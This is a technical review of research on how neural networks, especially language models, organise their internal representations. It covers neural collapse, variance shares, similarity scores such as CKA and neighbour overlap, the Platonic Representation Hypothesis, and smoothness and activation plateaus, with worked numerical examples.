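They also fine-tuned OLMo-2-1B from different points in its pretraining. Starting from later checkpoints gave a lower loss on new conversations like those used for fine-tuning, but the loss on a different set of conversations levelled off or rose slightly. The later checkpoints had a higher effective rank, but they had also seen more text, so the experiment can't show which of the two mattered.

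### Do language models collapse?

A language model is a classifier whose classes are the possible next tokens, so we can ask whether its activations undergo neural collapse. As discussed in the theory section, this is doubtful because there are too many tokens to form a simplex frame and the same text can continue in different ways. Collapse is also less likely because some tokens are far more common than others and training usually stops long before the loss approaches its minimum.

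*Linguistic Collapse* (Wu and Papyan, 2024) studied this with TinyStories, a collection of simple stories that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote. Over half of the sequences begin with "Once upon a time", and a comma follows in only three quarters of those. The activation vector for that opening therefore belongs to the class "comma" and to other classes, so the classes can't all shrink to separate points.

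Wu and Papyan trained 230 small transformers, with up to 205 million parameters, for 1, 3 or 10 passes through the stories. Some measures moved towards collapse with larger models and longer training: the classes became tighter by Wu and Papyan's measure, their means spread more evenly over a sphere, and the models' predictions agreed more often with a rule that picks the token whose class mean is nearest. But the means did not form a simplex frame, and they did not consistently line up with the classifier's weight vectors as the models grew.

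The result on tightness is hard to interpret because the measure divides variance by the fourth power of the distance between class means, as in the withdrawn version of Abrahao's paper. This ratio falls when all activations grow by the same factor, and Wu and Papyan found that class means did get longer in wider models and with more training. The agreement with the nearest-mean rule and the spread over a sphere don't have this problem, because rescaling all the activations doesn't change them.

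To separate collapse from model size, Wu and Papyan also trained 21 copies of one small model, varying only the order of the training data. Copies that agreed more with the nearest-mean rule tended to have a lower loss on new stories. This agreement accounted for 49% of the variation in loss, while tightness accounted for only 19%. So some aspects of collapse are associated with better prediction even at a fixed size, though another feature of the data order could have affected both.

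### Where the variance goes

Abrahao avoids the scaling problem by dividing the total variance into three shares. He labels each activation vector with the token that actually comes next, and a clustering algorithm groups the tokens' mean vectors into ten categories. The first share is the variation among contexts that precede the same token. The second is the variation among token means within a category, and the third is the variation among category means.

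Suppose activations lie on a line, with "cat" and "dog" in one category and "ran" and "sat" in another. The mean positions of the four tokens are 3, 1, −1 and −3, and each token appears in two contexts, with activations 6 units to either side of its mean. The variance is then 36 among contexts of the same token, 1 among tokens within a category, and 4 between categories. Context accounts for 88% of the total variance, and category for 10%.

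The measurements are close to this example. In 13 of 14 models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families, context accounted for 79% to 91% of the variance in the second-to-last layer. Differences between token means within a category accounted for 4% to 13%, and differences between categories for 4% to 12%. The exception was GPT-2 XL, where context accounted for 69% and categories for 28%. Abrahao attributes this to class means that lie almost along one line. Extending the measurement in eight of the models from about 500 common tokens to around 25,000 hardly changed the shares.

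The shares also showed no consistent trend with model size. This agrees with the Qwen3 comparison by Avidan and colleagues, in which larger models predicted words better but had slightly wider classes. It is compatible with some of the findings in *Linguistic Collapse*, because a model can agree more often with the nearest-mean rule while its classes stay wide, as long as most of the variation points away from rival means. The two studies used very different texts and models.

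The ten categories should not form an exact simplex frame either. Weight decay penalises the average weight vector of a category's tokens once per token, so the penalty is proportional to the number of distinct tokens in the category. Abrahao proves that in a simplified problem with two categories, the best lengths of the average vectors are inversely proportional to those numbers. A category with 300 tokens would have an average vector a third as long as that of a category with 100. In trained models, larger categories did tend to have shorter average vectors, but the effect was much weaker, with three times as many tokens corresponding to a vector roughly 3% to 33% shorter.

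### The information floor

The remaining variation doesn't disappear with more training. Abrahao argues that a model needs some of it to predict the right token within a category. If a category contains only "he" and "she", the model must give them different probabilities in different contexts to predict correctly. Its scores are linear in the activation vector, so contexts that require different probabilities must have different activation vectors.

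Abrahao turns this into an inequality, the information floor. Let q be the probability of "he" in a given context, assuming that the next word is one of the two, and let q̄ be its average over contexts. Let I be the average information, in natural units, that a context gives about which of the two words comes next. If the difference between the two words' weight vectors has a length of at most R, the variance D of the activations within the category satisfies

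D ≥ 16 q̄(1 − q̄) I / R².

The proof has three steps:

- For I to be large, q must vary between contexts. Its variance is at least q̄(1 − q̄)I.
- The function that converts a difference in scores into a probability has a slope of at most 1/4. The variance of the score difference is therefore at least 16 times the variance of q.
- The score difference is the inner product of the activation with a vector no longer than R, so its variance is at most R²D.

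If q is 0.9 in half of the contexts and 0.1 in the other half, then q̄ is 0.5, I is about 0.37 and the lower bound on the variance is 1.47/R². The activations in this example need a variance of at least 4.83/R², so the inequality holds by a wide margin. If q were 0.5 in every context, I would be zero and all the activations could be identical.

The floor rules out complete collapse, but it doesn't determine how much variation remains. Longer weight vectors lower the floor, so a network could make the variance very small by making R very large, though weight decay discourages this. The floor also applies to all the variation within a category, so it doesn't explain why context accounts for over 79% of the total variance in most models. Abrahao has proved the floor only for categories of two tokens. The general version is a conjecture, and for categories of about 500 tokens it would be weaker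 by a factor of 10,000 to 100,000.

Measurements in four models support part of the argument. Token means were more widely spread in categories where context gives more information about the next token, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.85 across all 16 combinations of model and grouping. The total variance within a category showed no such relationship. To check for circularity, Abrahao grouped tokens by part of speech and used the information measured in one model to predict the spread in another. The correlation was positive for all twelve ordered pairs of models, with a median of 0.76. These results link the information specifically to the spread of token means, which the theorem alone doesn't do.

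### Categories over the course of training

The same decomposition, applied to Pythia checkpoints, shows that categories form very early in training. They accounted for about 3% of the variance during the first 16 steps. Their share rose abruptly between steps 32 and 64 and peaked at 15% to 21% by step 512. Over thousands of further steps, it fell to between 5% and 7% while the share of context grew.

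In four of six model sizes, the category share later rose again by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8. In Pythia-160M, for example, it rose from 0.065 at step 4,000 to 0.114 at step 143,000. In Pythia-6.9B, it rose by only 12%. In Pythia-1B, the share ended at 0.046, and Abrahao has no explanation for this exception.

The late recovery could be partly an effect of the method. Abrahao clustered the tokens using the final checkpoint, then applied the same categories to all earlier checkpoints. Clustering finds groups that are far apart in the final model, which biases the comparison towards that model. Categories based on parts of speech avoid this bias because they don't depend on the activations.

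A second test used OLMo-2-1B. Abrahao fixed four criteria in advance, before measuring any checkpoint beyond the untrained model. Three of them passed:

- The category share was 0.201 after about 1 billion tokens, well above its values before and after.
- It reached a minimum of 0.083 at 21 billion tokens and recovered to 0.124 by 1.3 trillion. It was 0.108 at 4 trillion.
- The context share fell from 0.988 to 0.725, then rose to 0.803.

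The fourth criterion required the ordinary ratio of variance within and between categories to end at least 1.3 times as high as its early minimum, but it ended only 1.21 times as high. With parts of speech as the categories, the share peaked at 0.128, fell to 0.050 and recovered to 0.084, so the recovery in OLMo-2 is not just a result of clustering the final model.

Abrahao contrasts this recovery with Zhao and colleagues' results on synthetic languages, where groups based on meaning appeared early and then faded. The recovery mainly conflicts with the prediction that real language models would behave the same way. Zhao and colleagues left that question open, and they found that some groups survived when frequencies were unequal, as they are in real text.

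The rise, fall and recovery of the category share resemble the contraction, expansion and compression of the effective rank. The activations may be organised mainly by broad category while they occupy few directions, then spread into more directions as the model learns finer distinctions. Abrahao has not yet compared the timing of the two sequences on the same checkpoints, and the two papers measured different layers.

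### When the peak in intrinsic dimension appears

In trained language models, estimated intrinsic dimension peaks in the middle layers, while untrained models have no such peak. Cheng and colleagues found that in Pythia, the estimates grew and the peak became sharper over training. *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models* (Cheng and Antonello, 2024) followed Pythia-6.9B at nine checkpoints from step 1,000 to step 143,000. The peak emerged gradually, moved between layers and settled at layer 13. The architecture stayed the same while the peak moved, so architecture alone can't determine the peak's position.

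Cheng and Antonello also used each layer's activations to predict the brain activity of three people who listened to podcasts in a scanner. The layers with the highest intrinsic dimension gave the best predictions, and dimension and prediction accuracy had a correlation of 0.94 across all layers and checkpoints. Part of this correlation arises because both rose during training. But the layer that best predicted brain activity also ended up being the layer with the highest dimension, which a general upward trend would not explain.

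The estimated intrinsic dimension generally grew in every layer over training, although the effective rank of Pythia models fell in the later phase. Both can happen because stretching a cloud of points along one direction lowers its effective rank but leaves its intrinsic dimension unchanged. Across the layers of the final Pythia-6.9B model, intrinsic dimension correlated at 0.90 with the accuracy of the brain predictions, while the participation ratio had essentially no correlation with it. A claim that representations "expand" or "compress" during training therefore has to specify the measure.

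### Tracking individual concepts

All these measures describe the whole cloud or large parts of it. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2026), in *Capsule Lens*, propose a way to follow single concepts across checkpoints. They collect inputs that contain a concept, such as images with stripes, and enclose the activations in a region called a capsule. A capsule is the part of a cone between two spheres, defined by a central direction, a maximum cosine distance from that direction (the span), and a minimum and maximum vector length. Fitting a new capsule at each checkpoint shows whether the concept's region has turned, widened or moved outwards.

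On average, a capsule fitted to 50 examples contained 94% of new examples of the same concept. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a capsule fitted this way should contain about 94% of new examples whatever the shape of the cloud. If the 50 examples and a new one come from the same distribution, the new one has a 1 in 51 chance of being the longest, the same chance of being the shortest, and about the same chance of being the farthest from the central direction. It should therefore fall outside the capsule about 3 times in 51, or 6% of the time.

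A more demanding test is whether the capsule excludes inputs without the concept. Tang and colleagues test this on equal numbers of examples with and without the concept, so a score of 0.5 means no separation. Groups of related words in Qwen2.5-1.5B averaged 0.79, but visual concepts in the image encoder of Qwen2-VL-2B averaged only 0.504. At that score, about 93% of images without the concept also fall inside its capsule, so changes in the capsule mostly reflect how image activations in general have moved.

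Tang and colleagues applied the method to three kinds of training:

| Training | Main changes |
|---|---|
| CLIP, an image and text model, from scratch | Directions turned in every layer studied. The span grew in earlier layers and fell from 0.61 to 0.28 in the last |
| Qwen2-VL, reinforcement learning on questions about images | Directions turned almost only in the last layer studied, by about 13 degrees |
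| Qwen2.5-1.5B, RLVR on arithmetic word problems | Most regions barely changed, but a few narrowed or shifted |

The large changes in CLIP show that training from scratch rearranged its activations throughout the network. But the narrower span in the last layer may not mean that each concept became more distinct. The span depends on cosines, and a shift shared by all activations can also change those.

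The third case can be compared with the compression that Li and colleagues found under RLVR. Tang and colleagues tracked 18 mathematical concepts in five layers while accuracy on new problems rose from 51.2% to 53.6%. The clearest change was for the concept "minute" in the last layer studied. Its span fell from 0.711 to 0.594, which means that the angle between the central direction and the example farthest from it fell from about 73 to about 66 degrees. This was the most striking of 90 combinations of concept and layer, and a single unusual example can determine the span, so the finding that most regions barely moved is better supported. That finding suggests that a short run of RLVR can improve a model's answers slightly while leaving most of these regions almost unchanged, but the model was smaller than Tülu 3.1 and trained on only 500 problems.

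## Comparisons between independently trained networks

Two training runs usually start from different random weights. If a network's representations of the months form a circle after both runs, the circle probably comes from the data or the training method, but a circle that appears after only one may be an accident of that run. Researchers therefore compare separately trained networks, including those trained on different kinds of data, such as photographs and text.

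### Two similarity scores

The coordinates of a latent space are partly arbitrary, so researchers compare how each network relates the same inputs to one another. In representational similarity analysis, for example, they compare the distances between the inputs' representations in each network.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) does this with inner products. For each network, we subtract the average activation from every activation vector and make a table K of the inner products between all pairs of inputs. In its most common form, the score is

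CKA = Σ K_A(i, j) K_B(i, j) / √(Σ K_A(i, j)² × Σ K_B(i, j)²),

which is the cosine similarity between the two tables, each read as one long list. For the cat and truck photographs and the later layer that puts both cats at 1 and both trucks at −1, the CKA is 72/(18.11 × 4) = 0.994. Like the correlation of distances between these two layers, the score is nearly perfect despite the lost detail.

Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap depends only on which neighbours each input has. For every input, we find its k nearest neighbours in each network, calculate the fraction that appears in both lists, and average over the inputs. Suppose network A places a cat, a dog, a horse and a truck on a line at 0, 1, 3 and 7, and network B places them at 0, 1, 5 and 6. With k = 1, the cat and the dog are each other's nearest neighbours in both networks, and the truck's nearest neighbour is the horse in both. The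 horse's nearest neighbour is the dog in A but the truck in B. The overlap is therefore 3/4, compared with an expected 1/3 if neighbours were chosen at random.

Shifting, rotating, reflecting or uniformly scaling a representation doesn't change its CKA with another, but stretching one axis does. Changes in distance don't affect neighbour overlap if each point keeps the same neighbours. If a third network placed the inputs at the squares of A's positions (0, 1, 9 and 49), its overlap with A would be 1 but its CKA with A would be 0.94. The usual version of neighbour overlap ranks neighbours by cosine without centring, so adding the same vector to every activation can change it.

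### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) proposes that networks trained on different data with different objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real objects. In this analogy, a photograph and its caption are two shadows of one scene, and a network that learns enough from either kind of data would have to represent the scene itself.

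"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect independently trained networks to develop similar representations. First, fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks leaves networks less room to differ. Second, if a best representation exists, larger networks are more likely to be able to express it. Third, deep networks tend to find simple fits to their data, which also narrows the range of likely solutions.

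"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compares 78 image networks, grouped by their performance on a standard set of visual tasks. Networks in the strongest groups had more similar representations than those in the weakest. The paper also measures the neighbour overlap between image networks and language models, using Wikipedia images for the image networks and the images' captions for the language models. Language models that predicted text better had a higher overlap with the image networks, even though they had trained only on text. Those with a higher overlap also did better on tests of common sense and mathematics.

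These results show a trend, but the overlap itself is low. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the comparison for one image network and one language model on 1,024 image–caption pairs. With k = 10, the overlap was 0.135, so the networks shared an average of 1.35 of every ten neighbours. Chance would give an overlap of about 0.01. Huh and colleagues note that different senses may capture different information, which could prevent full convergence. Touch, for example, can convey an object's shape but not its colour.

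### Calibration against shuffled pairs

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that larger networks can get higher similarity scores without being more alike. One cause is width, because CKA between two unrelated sets of activations is above zero and grows with the number of coordinates relative to the number of inputs. The other is depth, because researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two networks with 12 and 24 layers offer 288 comparisons, while two with 24 and 48 offer 1,152, so the deeper pair has more chances of a high score.

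To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions so that they no longer match the images, then repeat the whole analysis, including the search for the highest score. They do this many times to find a threshold c that unrelated pairs exceed only about 5% of the time. A raw score s above c becomes (s − c)/(1 − c), and any other score becomes zero.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of image networks and language models. Before calibration, CKA had a correlation of 0.86 with the language models' ability. Calibration reduced this to 0.45, but the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that responds mainly to short distances showed no alignment after calibration. They conclude that networks increasingly agree on which inputs are neighbours, but not on how far apart they are.

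Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, dispute part of this conclusion. With n shuffled pairs, the expected neighbour overlap is k/(n − 1) in every layer, whereas the expected CKA is

√(PR_A × PR_B)/(n − 1),

where PR is the participation ratio of a layer's activations. With 1,024 pairs and participation ratios of 100 and 200, chance alone gives a CKA of 0.14. When the calibrated score is a maximum over layers, the threshold is close to the chance level of the layers with the highest participation ratios, even if the best match is between other layers.

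Calibration can turn an increase in similarity with model size into a decrease. For example, if the highest CKA rises from 0.20 for a small language model to 0.25 for a large one, while the threshold rises from 0.05 to 0.15, the calibrated score falls from 0.16 to 0.12. Shi and colleagues found such declines in three of four families of language models. The table gives the correlation between model size and the highest CKA, averaged over image networks.

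| Language models | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When they instead compared fixed layers, either in the middle of the networks or at the end, calibration did not change the direction of the CKA trend in any family. The loss that Gröger and colleagues found may therefore come from calibrating a maximum.

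Whether distances converge is still an open question. The LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA families each had only three sizes, too few for a reliable trend. The results also depend on how researchers prepare the activations. Huh and colleagues clip extreme values before scaling each vector to length 1. Without the clipping, the BLOOMZ trend halfway through the networks changed from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbour overlap. A few extreme coordinates can dominate the cosine similarity between two vectors, so clipping them may change which inputs count as neighbours. The trend in neighbour overlap is therefore less secure than it looked after calibration.

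### Neighbours in larger collections

In a collection of 1,024 captioned pictures, a car may have the same nearest neighbour in an image network and a language model because there is only one other car. In a much larger collection, the two nearest neighbours might both be reasonable but different, such as a car in the same pose for the image network and a caption naming the same make of car for the language model.

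Koepke and colleagues tested this by keeping the 1,024 original pairs as queries and searching for their neighbours among 15 million pairs. With k = 10, the overlap fell from 0.135 to 0.008. This is still about 12,000 times the chance level, so the networks share some structure. But an overlap below 1% is far from the full agreement that identical representations would show at every scale. Agreement between two image networks, or between two language models, stayed stable as the collection grew.

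When Koepke and colleagues kept k at 1% of the items as the collection grew, the overlap between images and text stayed stable too. They conclude that the two kinds of network agree on broad categories but arrange the items within a category differently. They also found that the trend with language-model ability levels off for recent models, and that longer captions did not produce agreement on fine details.

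Shi and colleagues point out that a fixed k picks out a smaller neighbourhood as the collection grows, so the score falls at least partly because it is measuring something different. They enlarged a collection of photographs from 256 to 16,384 while keeping k = 10. The median overlap between image networks and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085, while copies of one language model with different random starting weights showed almost no decline. This is evidence that the data and training method largely determine even the close neighbours in that model, but that switching from text to images changes them.

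*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) looks for agreement beyond small neighbourhoods by comparing networks' minimum spanning trees. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the smallest total length that connects all the inputs. More capable networks shared more of these links, even after calibration, but the trend flattened when the link lengths also had to agree. However, every such tree contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, and these links made up about 88% of the shared links in the pairs that Shi and colleagues examined. Most of the apparent large-scale agreement therefore repeats what neighbour overlap with k = 1 already measures.

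### Similarity before training

Usama and Chang's *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared 14 language models from eight families on 800 reasoning problems. The average CKA was 0.612 between trained models and 0.864 between untrained versions of the same models with random weights. Usama and Chang conclude that much of the similarity between language models comes from their architecture, and that training makes them less similar.

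Usama and Chang didn't calibrate these CKA scores, but inflation from width probably isn't the whole explanation, because neighbour overlap was also higher for untrained models (0.592 with k = 5) than for trained ones (0.435). Both values are far above the 0.006 expected by chance. The problems came from four tests and could form four groups, but picking neighbours at random within each group would raise the overlap only to about 0.025. A likelier reason is that even random layers tend to give similar vectors to similar texts, so untrained models would all reflect similarities in the problems' wording, format and length.

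The gap between trained and untrained models may depend on which layers are averaged. For trained models, Usama and Chang report a CKA of 0.944 in the middle layers but 0.274 in the later layers. The gap is also compatible with the trend that Huh and colleagues describe, since similarity could fall when training begins and rise again as models improve. But it does show that a high score between trained networks is weak evidence of shared learning unless it is compared with the score for the same networks before training.

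### Shared attributes as a cause

One explanation for agreement between trained networks builds on the linear representation hypothesis, which says that a network represents each attribute of the input as a direction. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, suppose that networks share each object's list of attributes but not the directions that represent them.

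Suppose every object has ten attributes, and a network represents each object as the sum of ten perpendicular vectors of equal length, one per attribute, with the sum having length 1. Two objects that share six attributes then have an inner product of 0.6. A second network that used completely different directions would give the same inner products and therefore the same neighbours. If the second network gave some attributes longer vectors than others, the inner products would change, but objects with many shared attributes would still tend to be close. This would explain why networks agree on neighbours more than on distances.

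Bangachev and colleagues tested the idea by training sparse autoencoders on the activations of many networks. The autoencoders' coefficients often agreed better between image and text networks than the original activations did. This fits the idea, but a sparse autoencoder also discards small variations, so part of the improvement could come from removing noise. Subtracting the average activation and scaling each vector to length 1 also consistently raised agreement, as expected if networks add different constant vectors to their activations.

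In the same study, language models and text-embedding models agreed more on common words than on rare ones. Their disagreement was roughly proportional to one over the square root of a word's frequency. The error of an average usually shrinks at the same rate as data is added, so some differences between networks may reflect too little training data for particular inputs.

### Joining two networks

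A more practical test is to connect two networks and see whether the combination works. In model stitching, researchers train a simple map, usually a matrix and a constant vector, from the early layers of one network to the late layers of another, while both networks stay fixed. Huh and colleagues describe a study in which Lenc and Vedaldi (2015) joined an image network trained on objects to one trained on places, and the combined network still performed well. Early layers were more interchangeable than late ones. Later, Merullo and colleagues used a single linear map to feed the output of an image network into a language model, which could then caption pictures and answer questions about them.

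A successful stitch shows that the second network can use the first one's information after a linear transformation. It doesn't show that the two spaces have the same geometry, because the trained map can rotate them and stretch some axes more than others. Two networks can therefore have a low CKA and still stitch together well.

Moschella and colleagues described each input by its similarity to a fixed set of reference inputs, called anchors, so they did not have to train a map. If the anchors are the first cat, at (2, 1), and the second truck, at (−1, −2), then the second cat, at (1, 2), has cosines of 0.8 and −1 with them. Rotating the whole space does not change these values, which are called relative representations. A decoder that takes such cosines as input can work with any network that produces similar ones. Huh and colleagues report that an encoder trained on English worked with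 a decoder trained on French. The method still needs anchors that correspond, such as translated sentences.

Translation without any paired examples is harder. Koepke and colleagues cite Jha and colleagues (2025) for a method based on cycle consistency, which requires that a vector translated into the other space and back ends up where it started. This requirement alone isn't enough to identify the right translation, because any reversible map meets it. The translated points must also fit the cloud of points in the other space, and even then more than one translation may fit. For example, the four photographs form a rectangle, and turning it by 180 degrees swaps the cats with the trucks but leaves the cloud unchanged. Unpaired translation can work only if the clouds have a similar shape and are irregular enough to fit together in only one way. Success is therefore stronger evidence of shared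 geometry than a stitch. Koepke and colleagues caution that such results between images and text come from restricted settings, such as collections with 100 classes, and don't carry over to large, realistic ones.

### The same function with different geometry

Koepke and colleagues also cite Kumar and colleagues' (2025) work on "fractured entangled representations" as evidence that networks can behave alike while their internal representations differ. Theiss and colleagues show how this can happen in small networks that learn XOR, a task in which the answer is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. Networks with two hidden units learned two kinds of solution. Both kinds gave the right answers on the task, but they computed different functions overall, and their tables of inner products were nearly uncorrelated.

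Units with no effect on the output can still change the table, as in the earlier example of a third unit in the cat and truck layer. Adding such units to one kind of XOR network made its table closely resemble that of the other kind, although the two networks still computed different functions.

Theiss and colleagues built these examples by hand, but ordinary training can also leave the geometry undetermined. An autoencoder with one encoder weight e and one decoder weight w outputs ew times its input, so perfect reconstruction requires only that ew = 1. If g is the slope of the loss with respect to ew, gradient descent in very small steps changes e at the rate −gw and w at the rate −ge. The difference e² − w² therefore stays constant, because its rate of change is −2gew + 2gew = 0. A run with positive weights ends at e = w = 1 if this difference starts at zero, and at e = 3 and w = 1/3 if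 it starts at about 8.9. The two runs produce identical outputs, but the hidden activations in the second are three times as large.

CKA would ignore this difference in scale if the representation had only one coordinate, but with several, each direction can have its own scaling factor, which brings the CKA below 1. More data can't remove the differences between these factors, because they come from the starting weights. Weight decay can reduce them because it favours solutions with a smaller e² + w², which is 2 for the first solution and 9.1 for the second.

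Shi and colleagues proved a general version of this for linear autoencoders and tested it by training many. Without weight decay, none of the 48 pairs of runs at any finite sample size had a CKA within 0.01 of 1. With weight decay, pairs reliably met this standard once each run had at least 4,096 examples. Image classifiers matched the theory less closely. In networks trained on 250,000 images, all 96 pairs of runs agreed on neighbours even without weight decay, contrary to the researchers' prediction. In these experiments, distances depended more on the training procedure than neighbours did.

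### Shared computation

A similarity score compares activations but does not measure what later layers do with them. This is why the damaged language model that Han repaired could closely resemble the original and still predict text far worse. Usama and Chang found a related pattern across separate language models. In each model, they located the first layer from which a probe could predict whether the model's answer would be correct. The average CKA between models was 0.875 before that layer and 0.274 after it. Models that encode a question similarly can therefore differ greatly in the layers that produce the answer.

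Similarity was also higher on problems that most models got wrong (0.897) than on those most got right (0.830). The difference was clear for science questions and common misconceptions, almost absent for common sense, and reversed for mathematics. Model pairs can be more alike on the problems they get wrong, even within one test, so high similarity doesn't show that they have found the same correct method.

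Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, argue that similarity scores also do not determine what an activation represents. They use a problem from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, in which an internal state occurs when a system sees a dog, but also when it sees a horse in poor light. The state could represent dogs, with the horse as a mistake, or it could represent anything that looks like a dog. Two networks could respond in exactly this way, and their similarity score would be the same under either interpretation. They suggest that the answer depends on how the rest of the system uses the state, so finding it requires studying the later layers and the tasks they perform.

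## Smoothness: what happens between and around data points

Similarity scores depend only on the points where inputs land. They don't describe the space between those points, which matters when someone blends two representations or adds a little noise to one. People who call a latent space smooth may mean any of three things:

- A small move in the space changes the output only slightly.
- Every point on a path between two data points decodes to something plausible, such as a realistic picture.
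- As a network reads a sequence, its successive activation vectors lie close to a straight line.

A space can have one of these properties without the others. For example, a decoder that fades one portrait into another changes its output gradually, but the halfway image is a double exposure rather than a plausible face.

### How a layer stretches a small step

Suppose a layer, or a stack of layers, turns an input x into Φ(x). Its Jacobian J is a table of slopes: the entry in row i and column j is the rate at which output coordinate i changes as input coordinate j grows. For a very small step v, Φ(x + v) ≈ Φ(x) + Jv. The squared length of the step after the layer is therefore

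‖Jv‖² = (Jv)ᵀ(Jv) = vᵀ(JᵀJ)v.

The matrix G = JᵀJ is the pullback metric. It gives the latent-space length of a step in the input space.

The layer from the first section has a weight matrix with rows (2, 0) and (−1, 1), followed by a ReLU. At the input (1, 2), both units are active, so J is the weight matrix and G has the rows (5, −1) and (−1, 1). A step of (0.1, 0) has a squared length of 5 × 0.01 = 0.05 after the layer, so its length is about 0.22. At the input (2, 1), the ReLU switches off the second unit, and G has the rows (4, 0) and (0, 0). A step of (0, 0.1) then has a length of zero after the layer, because it doesn't change the output.

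The Jacobian norm is the largest factor by which J stretches any step, and it equals the square root of G's largest eigenvalue. It is 2.29 at (1, 2) and 2 at (2, 1). The volume element, √det G, is the factor by which the layer multiplies small areas. It is 2 at (1, 2) and 0 at (2, 1). The layer's Lipschitz constant is the largest Jacobian norm at any input, which is 2.29 here. A single steep spot can determine the Lipschitz constant of a whole network, so a high value is weak evidence of how steep the network is at typical inputs.

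### Stretching near decision boundaries

Zavatone-Veth, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Neural networks learn to magnify areas near decision boundaries*, studied where training increases the volume element. They first showed that in a very wide network with one hidden layer and random weights, the volume element depends only on the input's length, so it is unrelated to most tasks. They then trained small networks to separate the points on either side of a wavy line. The volume element first peaked in arbitrary places, but peaks formed along the line as the networks learned the task.

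When a handwritten 7 was blended pixel by pixel into a 6, the trained network's volume element was largest near the middle, where the network's answer changed, and small near the two real digits. A 34-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 showed the same pattern, and the contrast increased with depth. The volume element was also large near boundaries the network had put in the wrong place, but not between three correctly classified images of one class. The stretching therefore seems to follow the network's own decisions.

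Neural collapse gives one reason to expect this. If training pulls the 7s and the 6s into tight clusters that are far apart, the activations have to cross the gap somewhere on the way from a 7 to a 6. If they barely move near either end of the path, they must cover most of the distance in the middle.

Training without labels can also produce this stretching. Barlow Twins, a self-supervised method, produced similar stretching near the boundaries of a linear probe, though SimCLR, another such method, showed no clear pattern. The main weakness of the evidence is that blended photographs are unrealistic and cover only a small part of the possible images. As a partial check, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues found that the volume element was larger on average for ambiguous digits from a generative model than for ordinary digits. They leave open whether the stretching helps with new images. Too much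 of it could make a classifier oversensitive to small changes.

### Flat regions in language models

In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern in language models. They took pairs of prompts that differed only in the last word, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same prompt with "in" instead of "very". Let A and B be the last token's activation vectors after the first layer for the two prompts. For each of 50 values of α between 0 and 1, they replaced A with A + α(B − A), ran the remaining layers and measured how far the final activation had moved from its original position.

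In Qwen2-0.5B, the output stayed nearly constant at first, changed abruptly, and then stayed nearly constant again. Janiak and colleagues call the flat parts stable regions. The weekday activations that Gupta and colleagues studied are consistent with this, since small changes had less effect near a weekday than between two of them.

When the last words had similar meanings, as in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output changed at a steady rate. Janiak and colleagues conclude that similar prompts probably share a region, and a larger analysis of prompt pairs supports this. However, because they divided each change by the total change for that pair, the result shows that the output changed evenly, but not that it changed little. The contrast between similar and dissimilar pairs was also weaker in larger Qwen2 models, so it is less certain that the flat regions match meaning than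 that they exist.

To test the effects of size and training, the researchers used 1,000 pairs of unrelated passages from books. In the OLMo and Qwen2 families, with models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, the jumps were steeper in larger models. In OLMo models with random weights, the output changed almost evenly, and the jumps became steeper during training. This sharpening levelled off earlier in the 1-billion-parameter model than in the 7-billion one. The maximum slope of each individual curve also rose, so the average curve did not become steeper only because the jumps happened at more similar values of α.

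The regions are much larger than the pieces on which a ReLU network is exactly linear. Between two dissimilar prompts, the output typically jumped once while hundreds or thousands of units in the last layer switched sign. Most of these switches therefore had little effect on the output.

*Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous* (Marro, Evangelista and colleagues, 2025) reports that models including Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Mistral represent sentences as continuous functions over a continuous input space. Such a function can still have sharp edges, because it can be flat in most places and very steep in a few.

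### What it takes to leave a flat region

Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in several other model families, but not in Gemma. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) later found flat regions, called activation plateaus, in six models, including Gemma-2-9B. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim rotated each activation towards a chosen direction, keeping its length fixed, instead of moving it in a straight line, because a straight line between two activations usually passes through shorter vectors. They changed activations at an early layer and measured the effect at the second-to-last layer. Shinkle and Heimersheim had found in *Activation plateaus where and how they emerge* (2025) that plateaus are clearer when more layers separate the change from the measurement.

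Superposition may explain plateaus. In the pentagon of five features, the ReLU removed the small errors caused by overlapping directions. A network that computes with many overlapping features needs such error correction in many places, so it should filter out small random disturbances but respond more readily to a change along a real feature.

To test this, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim took pairs of candidate features, such as gender and wealth, and found the angle at which each one broke the plateau. They derived the gender direction from pairs of prompts such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". They then tried mixtures of the two directions and fitted the equation

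(s cos φ / s₁)ᵖ + (s sin φ / s₂)ᵖ = 1,

where φ sets the mixture, s is the sine of the angle at which the mixture breaks the plateau, and s₁ and s₂ are the values for the two separate directions. If p is 2, the model doesn't single out the two directions from their mixtures. If p is larger, a mixture has to go further before the plateau breaks.

The fitted p was about 2.3 for directions from contrasting prompts, between 2 and 2.3 for sparse autoencoder directions, and about 2 for random directions. When s₁ and s₂ are equal, a p of 2.3 means that s has to be only about 5% larger for an even mixture than for either direction alone. The result agrees with what error correction predicts and recurred in all six models, but the effect is small and doesn't prove that the chosen directions are the model's own features.

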